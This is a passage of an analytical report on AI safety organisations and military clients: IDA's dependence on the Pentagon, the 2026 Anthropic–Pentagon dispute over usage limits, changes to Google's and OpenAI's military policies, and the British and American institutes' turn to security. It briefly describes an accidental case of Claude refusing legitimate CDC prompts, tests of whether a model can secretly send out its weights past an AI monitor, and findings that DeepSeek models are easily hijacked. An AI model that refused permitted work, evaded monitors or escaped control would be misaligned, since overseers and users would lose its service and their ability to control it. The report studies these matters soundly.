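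This was a much larger source of pressure than Blair's EDO shares, though there is no evidence that IDA adjusted its answer. The senators had asked mainly about Blair. The inspector general established the dates but did not treat IDA's dependence on the Pentagon as a conflict of interest. IDA's conflict rules, as the report describes them, covered the outside interests of employees and trustees. A center cannot recuse itself the way an employee can withdraw from a study that affects a company, because it would have to avoid everything that matters to its sponsor and so give up its purpose.

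By conventional standards, IDA had looked unusually free of conflicts. In 1996 it was the only one of the eight organizations running the Pentagon's centers that did no work outside its FFRDC role. That kept commercial clients away but left IDA with fewer alternatives if the Pentagon became unhappy with it. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned that the centers' reputation as honest brokers depends at least as much on insulation from their customers as on insulation from private industry. The restrictions on business insulate the centers much more from industry than from their customers.

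IDA's exposure became clearer in 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made deep cuts to the Pentagon's weapons testing office. CBS News reported that he called much of the office's work "redundant" and "nonessential," and that the cuts also affected IDA, which supplies the office with technical analysis. Nothing suggests that he was punishing IDA for a finding, but no conflict-of-interest rule could have protected IDA from the Pentagon's decision to cut its own office.

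The 2025 rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, in *FAR Overhaul*, does not address this problem. It keeps the five-year reviews and the ban on organizational conflicts of interest. *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), which compares the old and new texts, shows that some of the wording is firmer. The old text said the government did not intend centers to use their privileged access to compete with private companies, and the new one says they must not. Neither version requires a sponsor to get an outside opinion on whether its center is independent.

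The rewrite is still provisional. According to *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, agencies have been using the new terms while the government makes them permanent, a process that began on June 23, 2026, with proposals for 20 parts of the regulation. The general rules on organizational conflicts are also unsettled. *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a guide by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports that officials did not carry out a proposal to move these rules to another part of the regulation and planned to issue a policy later.

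The Pentagon has also been reviewing the centers themselves. Joseph Jewell, the official who supervises them, led an assessment of the Pentagon's research establishment that identified almost 90 separate bodies, DefenseScoop reported. One of its main recommendations was dedicated construction money for research and testing facilities, according to ExecutiveGov. Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) describes a further review, proposed in March 2026, that would look for work that duplicates or competes with commercial industry. Such a review could stop a center from spreading into work that companies do well, but it would not show whether the center can safely contradict its sponsor.

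Congress's concerns have changed little since the 1990s. Gallo (2026), in the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, lists oversight, competition with companies, contracts awarded without competition, the condition of facilities, and "mission creep," meaning the centers' spread into new activities. The list omits dependence on the sponsor, as does the Federation of American Scientists' argument that FFRDCs could judge AI models impartially because they do not need developers' money. FFRDCs depend on government funding, and an agency that wants to use a model may care about the result as much as its developer does.

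An AI safety organization cannot recuse itself from its client, but it can disclose how much it depends on that client. Each evaluation could state what share of the organization's income comes from the agency and whether the agency had already committed to the system when it ordered the test. If the first page of the F-22 study had given the dates of the decision and the analysis, Congress could have seen that the decision came first.

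## Contract limits on military use

A company that sells AI models to the military can try to restrict how they are used by writing limits into the contract. If the company claims a safety mission, these limits show what work it refuses, which helps outsiders judge whether it has drifted from that mission. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drop two such limits. Anthropic kept them, and the government responded by trying to cut it off from every defense contractor in the country.

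### What Anthropic sold and what it refused

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship grew. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the department's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

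Anthropic gave defense customers looser terms than it gave the public. By January 2026, its policy for defense work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department had not treated either prohibition as a security risk.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It later told the court that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded."

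Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported lawful foreign intelligence work but considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and said the department had not accepted his offer to work together on their reliability.

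The limit on weapons could therefore expire as models improve, without any change in Anthropic's principles. A company under pressure from a large customer would be tempted to decide that its models had become reliable enough. It could guard against this by publishing in advance what test results would justify lifting the limit, but Amodei's statement does not do so. The statement describes what Anthropic refused, but it mentions the "expansive terms" the company had offered without listing the restrictions it was ready to drop.

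### The deadline and the designation

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Amodei was already exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

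Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic, though the department would keep using Claude for up to six months.

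The formal letter that Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower, excluding the company from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said the vast majority of customers were unaffected. That same morning, Michael had sent him revised contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

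When the Air Force threatened RAND's budget over the B-70, RAND could look for other clients, but Hegseth's announcement also threatened Anthropic's business with other clients. The July agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Capping the Pentagon's share of Anthropic's income would not have protected the company, because many of the customers at risk were private companies that also worked for the military.

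### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws. The older one dates from 2010 and covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's actions in March with an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on August 27.

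She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The government's later conduct also did not suggest that it feared sabotage. Michael had kept negotiating, and by April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. News reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

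Under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the designation, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against the department's need for AI during a war. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the department.

The 2018 law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its operation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority read those words. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao took "manipulate" to mean simply to control, so the law could apply to a company with good intentions, because what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented,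 arguing that Congress had meant to stop deliberate, deceptive subversion.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that the department kept expanding its business with Anthropic until the contract talks failed, even though the company had advocated limits on AI since its founding. That is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute. But Hegseth's wider ban would have stopped a defense contractor from using Claude to write its advertisements. The need for dependable military software does not explain that restriction, and Lin's finding of retaliation explains it better.

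The appeals court held that the lack of advance notice before the penalty had done no harm, because Anthropic later made its case to the department and lost, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department took until June 3 to reject that appeal, so a company in Anthropic's position may need to withstand the penalty for months before anyone reconsiders it.

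On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it. The petition was still undecided on November 20. Lin's ruling has set aside the designation under the 2010 law, but the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department had nearly replaced Claude.

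Anthropic kept its limits but lost the military as a client. The military could turn to other suppliers, much as the Navy kept its missile designers when MIT gave up the Draper Laboratory.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that military decisions belong to officials who answer to voters. Soldiers answer to an elected president, Congress writes the laws that bind them, and voters can remove both. Nobody elected Anthropic's directors, so if a contract forbids an operation that the law allows, a private company has made a decision about the use of force that the public cannot reverse. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Amodei accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

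One supplier's limits might be tolerable, but the armed forces buy from thousands of companies. If each could attach its own ethical terms, a commander would have to check many usage policies before acting, and some of them might conflict. The companies might also choose terms that AI safety researchers would oppose. For example, a supplier could refuse to let the military use its software to investigate civilian casualties.

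Contract limits also need interpretation, sometimes urgently. Reasonable people disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance and how much a human must do before a weapon stops being autonomous. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policies. But if Michael's account is right, the department had good reason to worry, because an officer under attack cannot wait for a company's approval.

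Michael's most serious technical charge was that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government largely backed away from the claim. Katsas made a better version of the argument in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said that AI would be "totally different" three months later. The majority said the department cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber." It will therefore need each new version, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves through training.

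Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in a statement quoted by WFMD that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Anthropic forbids both uses. By Parnell's account, the dispute was always about authority over how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping some control over the military's lawful use of it.

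### The replies

Thayer's concession leaves Anthropic a good deal of room, since any seller may decline a sale. Amodei said the Pentagon was free to choose contractors closer to its own views, and he offered to help it switch. Hegseth told him that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A contract limit gives the seller little veto power if the customer can escape it by changing suppliers. This argument would be weaker if only two or three companies could make the necessary models and they all insisted on the same terms, but the Pentagon was not in that position in February 2026.

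Amodei's reply about the law is even stronger. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of almost anyone's life, across the whole population. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal does not answer Amodei's objection, which is to legal collection. The democratic argument for "all lawful uses" assumes that legislators have considered the use in question, but many of the relevant laws are older than the technology.

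Still, the proper way to fix an outdated law is to pass a new one. A contract limit binds only one supplier, which can give it up in its next negotiation. Such limits can at best delay a harmful use while Congress decides, so they are more useful to a company that also lobbies for legislation.

The reliability argument does not depend on anyone's politics. In an email on January 15, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in conducting operations. Even if the department tests the models itself and accepts the risk, soldiers and civilians, who have no part in the contract, would bear much of it. A manufacturer that expects its product to kill the wrong people therefore has reason to do more than include a warning.

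The Pentagon's arguments justify buying from someone else, but not punishing a supplier for openly stating what it will not sell. Retired officers, former service secretaries, and OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. So did the Institute for Security and Technology, jointly with former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta. The institute works with national security practitioners and still opposed the Pentagon in public, which a captured adviser would avoid doing.

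The appeals court's reading of the law could discourage other companies from setting limits on military use. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described a narrower threat. Unless a higher court or Congress changes the rule, an AI safety company that proposes such limits to the Pentagon risks the designation, which would do much more harm than losing the contract.

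### Google and OpenAI change their policies

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed those pledges. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. By December 2025 its Gemini model was running on GenAI.mil.

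Google's change to its principles was mostly an announced revision, because it published the new principles and gave reasons that others could dispute. It did not explain why it dropped the pledge on weapons in particular. Google was never an AI safety organization, so it had less of a mission to drift from, but its experience shows that a voluntary pledge may last less than seven years.

OpenAI, whose stated mission is to make sure advanced AI benefits all of humanity, handled its first change worse. Until January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. OpenAI deleted those words in a rewrite that it said made the policy clearer, and defended the change only after the journalist Sam Biddle asked about it. It then said that some national security work, such as cybersecurity research with DARPA, fitted its mission. The change was small at the time, since OpenAI still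 banned using its models to develop weapons. But a company that removes a limit without saying so fails the test for an open change of strategy, even if it gives good reasons later.

OpenAI was more open about its 2026 agreement to supply models for classified work, which it announced within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with personal data bought from companies.

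The added wording addresses much of Amodei's complaint about commercial data, although the meaning of "intentional" is open to dispute. The limit on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on rules that the Pentagon can rewrite. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of some weapon and no law required it, the contract would permit that use without OpenAI having to change its policy or announce a revision.

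| Company | What it gave up | What it stated in 2026 | How the public learned of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons | No general pledge on weapons | Google published new principles in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Its ban on military and warfare uses | No autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control; no intentional surveillance of Americans | A journalist noticed the 2024 change; OpenAI published the 2026 terms |
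| Anthropic | Most restrictions on defense customers, in its 2025–26 offer | No fully autonomous weapons; no mass surveillance of Americans | Amodei announced the limits he kept; court papers describe the offer |

Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. He was writing about a rival that had just taken over his client, so the wording of the two companies' limits is better evidence than his opinion. That wording is still incomplete evidence, because a company can announce a policy without letting outsiders check what it signed. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

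### What a supplier can see after delivery

A limit on use also depends on whether the supplier would learn of a violation. According to the Northern District of California's order, Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the department gives Claude. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The department and outside cloud companies test each new model before using it, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests. Lin described the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as "purely contractual."

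Anthropic's inability to see or change what the military did with its model helped it in Lin's court, because it made sabotage harder to suspect. It also left Anthropic with no way to find out whether the department was keeping its promise. A supplier with better monitoring would have more meaningful limits but would look more like the meddling vendor Michael described. OpenAI says it keeps its models on cloud servers, runs its own safety checks and involves employees with security clearances. If so, it can see more than Anthropic could, though it may not be free to tell anyone what it finds.

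A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which needs no monitoring. Something similar happened by accident in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusals are imprecise because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. An analyst who asks Claude to summarize a thousand phone records could be tracing a spy or watching a protest movement. The majority in Washington also treated Anthropic's control over Claude's training as part of the security risk.

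Without monitoring, Anthropic could still ask how its technology was used, but asking also proved risky. In his memo, Michael complained that the company's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, the data company through which the military used Claude, about the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection to the use. Michael still counted the question as evidence of hostility, which may discourage other suppliers from asking.

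### Claude and the Maven targeting system

Project Maven continued after Google left. Palantir built the version that the US military used in the war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, the day after Hegseth announced the designation. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system reportedly ran Claude at the time (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* also describes Claude as in use in the conflict. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in Iran (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*) and says that humans make the final decisions.

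An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to *Newsweek*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. None of these accounts establishes that Claude was involved in choosing the school.

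Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He may well have been telling the truth, since his company could not see the department's prompts. A safety organization learns mainly from failures, but more than three months after the deaths, a company founded to make AI safe could not find out whether its model had contributed to them.

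Even perfect monitoring might have found no breach of contract. Anthropic's limit covers weapons that take humans out of the decision entirely, and Amodei calls partly autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy. The limit therefore allows a system that suggests targets for an officer to approve, however quickly the officer works. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though many people can share that work, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target. But a limit meant to preserve human judgment should address the time and information that the human must have.

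An AI safety company could ask for the right to learn about failures without the right to interfere. The department would keep records of how it used the model, and its inspector general would check a sample against the contract each year. The company would get a short report on any breaches and on any serious accident involving its model. Because the company could not stop an operation, this should answer Michael's main worry. The arrangement would still depend on what the company could do about a breach. Henderson complained, in a passage quoted by CCIA, that on the D.C. Circuit's reading, a contractor "willing and able to enforce" limits that the department finds unreasonable is already a supply chain risk.

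## When a safety institute's mandate turns to security

A minister can change the purpose of a government safety institute without having to threaten it, as happened to the British and American AI safety institutes in 2025. Such an institute cannot refuse the change and sue, as Anthropic could with the Pentagon's terms. An open change of strategy does not count as mission drift under the definition used here, and a government that both owns an institute and uses its work can announce one at any time.

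Safety and security are overlapping but distinct missions. In engineering, a safe system does not harm people, property or the environment, whether or not anyone intends harm. Security is protection against people who intend harm. Stopping a chatbot from helping a terrorist make a pathogen serves both aims, whereas a missile battery that shoots down a friendly aircraft is a safety failure with no attacker. The missions differ most over harm that the state itself may cause. A security ministry looks for threats from criminals, hostile countries and perhaps runaway machines, but seldom treats its own agencies as threats.

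### What Britain changed

Fifteen months after the institute's founding, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, national security and protection from crime would be "founding principles" of British AI policy from that day. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It would also assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organization. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

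Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change." In a statement to Parliament ten days later, he said the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). He was mostly right. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them warning of profound implications for national security, among other things (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The institute's November 2023 founding plan listed four subjects for testing: capabilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of human control.

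| Subject | Founding plan, 2023 | After the change of name |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | Included | Continued, with details of the scientific work withheld |
| Loss of human control | Included | Continued, with new money and a new team |
| Bias | Included among effects on society | Dropped |
| Crime | No separate heading | New team with the Home Office |

Kyle (2025) explained the decision on bias in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. He wrote that other programs in his department were dealing with bias and that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations," but he gave no evidence for the second claim. Dividing the work this way is defensible, but a program that pays for technical fixes to bias is unlikely to get the access that companies give the institute to test models before release.

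Dstl's role is hard to assess. The press release presented the partnership as new, while Kyle's letter described an existing collaboration on what advanced AI can do in "dual-use" science, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Neither document says that Dstl pays the institute or orders its tests, but Dstl still counts as a defense client here because it uses the work. Dual-use science is the only risk area in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* whose details the institute declines to publish, so outsiders can see least of the work that brings it closest to the military.

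### Work on loss of control

The institute's work on AI escaping human control grew after the name change. If the new name had led to mission drift, this work would probably have suffered first, because the threat involves no human adversary and can seem remote to a security official. The research agenda, which followed about three months after the announcement, made "autonomous systems" one of six areas of risk. The institute had built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. One tests whether a model can secretly send out its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, while another AI monitors it doing a legitimate job.

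The AI Security Institute also has a team working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. When the team introduced its plans online, it wrote that no known technical safeguard would be reliable for systems beyond human-level general ability. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants from a fund for alignment research, which had grown to £27 million with partners' contributions. Around the same time, it was hiring for a new team on loss of control. The institute wrote in the job advertisement that this team would draw on expertise available only within government, especially in the national security community.

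In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the institute was studying both the abilities an AI would need to evade control and its tendency to misbehave, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October the government said it would consider covering loss of control in a cyber security bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The institute was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

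On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee. The institute wrote, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

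Britain's institute did not drift away from the loss-of-control problem, judging by its agenda, spending and findings. Two doubts remain. First, the whole institute was growing, to more than 100 technical staff by 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Work on loss of control could have grown while its share of the total fell. Second, the November letter suited Burnham, who was seeking an international agreement on AI. Telling ministers not to adopt a system they had already chosen would have been a harder test of the institute's independence.

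The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. At the time, the institute was testing Anthropic's models for danger. There is no sign that the agreement affected any test, but the government's position resembled that of the Pentagon, which had committed itself to the F-22 before it asked IDA to analyze the purchase.

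As one would expect under a security mandate, the research agenda also has no area specifically about how ministries, police or armed forces use AI. Its six areas include work on autonomous systems and on effects on society, which could touch the subject. Kyle removed bias from the institute's remit, and bias in a welfare or policing system is one of the more common ways a government's AI can harm its own citizens.

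### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, already had close ties to defense before it was renamed. In November 2024, under President Biden, it set up a task force to test AI's risks to national security. The members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department's laboratories.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. According to his department's announcement, the center would be the AI industry's main contact in government and would focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would develop and run tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, examine rival countries' models,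 and represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation.

Lutnick changed more than Kyle did. The American center now has instructions to guard against foreign regulations that its government considers unnecessary, though an institute meant to reduce harm from AI might sometimes favor such rules. The word "demonstrable" also matters, because nobody can fully demonstrate a loss of human control until it has happened, whereas researchers can show in testing that a model helps with a cyberattack. The center's staff could still study early signs, such as models that deceive their testers, but they would have to persuade officials that these signs count.

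In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The center found that attackers could hijack them more easily than leading American models, and that common tricks for getting around safeguards worked on them far more often. Anyone considering DeepSeek needed to know this, and a safety institute could well have run the same tests. But the choice of subject followed the government's rivalry with China, and the result pleased both the government and American companies. The center also kept looking for flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, sometimes with its British counterpart, and that work is better evidence than the DeepSeek evaluation that it still did safety work.

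By September 2026 American agencies were reviewing new models before release, and the White House asked the leading companies to withhold them from Britain's institute until those reviews were done. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain got its access back after 17 days. The British institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says the dispute reached Parliament after the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model.

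### Pressure on the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has a much broader purpose than AI safety, but it is a useful case because it is a charity with its own trustees. Kyle could not change its mission just by announcing a new one. In July 2025 he wrote to its chair, pressing for defense and national security to become the core of its work and raising the possibility of a funding review.

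A group of staff then complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They raised eight concerns and warned that the threat to the institute's funding put it in danger of collapse, according to Briefly's *Charity Commission warns Alan Turing Institute of its legal duties after complaints*. The institute responded publicly by promising to "double down" on defense, national security and sovereign capabilities, Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reported. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September. By then the commission had opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025).

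Kyle's letter only partly explains this trouble, because the institute was already divided before Innes left. More than 90 staff had complained to the board the year before about cost-cutting and redundancies, according to Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers*. An earlier complaint to UK Research and Innovation, the government body that oversees the institute's funding, had led to an independent investigation that found no concerns.

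The Charity Commission eventually gave the trustees formal advice and guidance about their duties, but this did not reverse the turn toward defense. Such advice is one of a regulator's milder measures and is not a finding of wrongdoing. Jennifer Sigafoos, quoted in Briefly, took it to mean that the commission was not fully satisfied with what the trustees had done.

The Alan Turing Institute has turned toward security, but not completely. In October 2026 a job advertisement in its *Vacancy Search Results* listed the main areas of research as environment, sustainability, defense and national security, and fundamental AI. The list omitted health, which the institute had promised a year earlier to expand along with defense, though one advertisement is thin evidence that health is no longer a priority. In November an academic review found the institute on the right trajectory after a turbulent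 period, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026), but an institute can give better value for money while moving away from the work its researchers joined it to do.

The Air Force threatened RAND over one finding, on the B-70, whereas Kyle pressed the Turing Institute to change its agenda. His kind of pressure is probably more effective, because a new agenda determines which findings are produced long after an argument over a single finding would have ended. Kyle made his demand in a letter that became public, so the institute's staff and its regulator could at least respond to it.

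### The charge that AI safety has weakened military safety

Defense work may change safety organizations, but Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the AI field has also harmed defense, because its loose talk of "safety" has helped to lower the standards for military systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

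The older standards treat how large a risk is and how much risk people are willing to accept as separate questions. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, held that in a democracy technical experts should answer only the first. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk in ordinary life. Engineers apply similar limits to equipment. On one widely used scale, a safety device at the lowest level may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and one at the highest level no more than once in 10,000. A "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

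Khlaaf and West say that AI companies use established safety terms without keeping their meaning. A safety case, for example, is supposed to show that a system meets a target society has already set, but Google DeepMind's framework uses one to help set the target that a model's safeguards must meet. Other proposals include a promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" but don't define the term or give a number. Companies also rely on general tests of ability and on "red-teaming," in which people probe a model for harmful answers. Neither shows how a model will perform in a particular military job. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a specific design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

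They worry that a military buyer will see familiar words and assume that an AI system has met the standard those words usually imply. A buyer who fears losing an arms race with China then has a reason not to look closely.

This is convincing as a criticism of language and method. An officer cannot learn from a general test score how often a model will mistake a bus for a missile launcher. Without a limit agreed in advance, the company that built the model ends up deciding what failure rate is acceptable.

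Khlaaf and West have much weaker evidence that AI safety language lowered a military standard. One example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group meant to create a way to evaluate large AI models for defense. According to Khlaaf and West, it tested general capabilities instead of using established safety methods, and its work passed to a new unit for "rapid" experimentation. They acknowledge that few details of that unit's testing methods are available. The Pentagon did choose a different approach, but it wanted AI quickly and might have made the same choice if nobody had ever used the phrase "AI safety."

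They also quote Vice President JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. They think he could dismiss safety so easily because AI researchers' use of the word had lost its connection to reliable power plants and working weapons. It seems at least as likely that he just wanted fewer restrictions.

Khlaaf and West are partly right that Britain's institute takes an approach similar to Task Force Lima's. The institute tests general capabilities, and its research agenda sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. But to map the ways AI could escape control, it relies partly on fault tree analysis, a method for tracing a failure back to its possible causes that Khlaaf and West themselves list among the well-established techniques. The institute says it adapted this and a related method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Most of its published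 work is also about what criminals, hostile states or the models themselves might do, and is not meant to show that a system is fit for soldiers to use.

The institute's tests would weaken a defense standard if someone at the Ministry of Defence treated them as clearance for military use. An AI safety organization can make that mistake less likely by stating on the first page of every evaluation which use it covers, what failure rate it found and who decided that the rate was acceptable. If nobody has set a limit on the failure rate, the organization should say so and avoid calling the document a safety case.

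### What a security mandate can buy

Supporters of the change can point out that Britain's institute went on to test more than 30 advanced models, make access agreements with the main developers and expand its technical staff. In July 2026 Burnham broke up its parent department, which could have left it without a home in government, but he moved it to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The American institute survived a change of president, which was far from certain given how the new administration spoke about AI safety. Its staff may well have kept their jobs partly because cyberattacks and biological weapons worried both parties.

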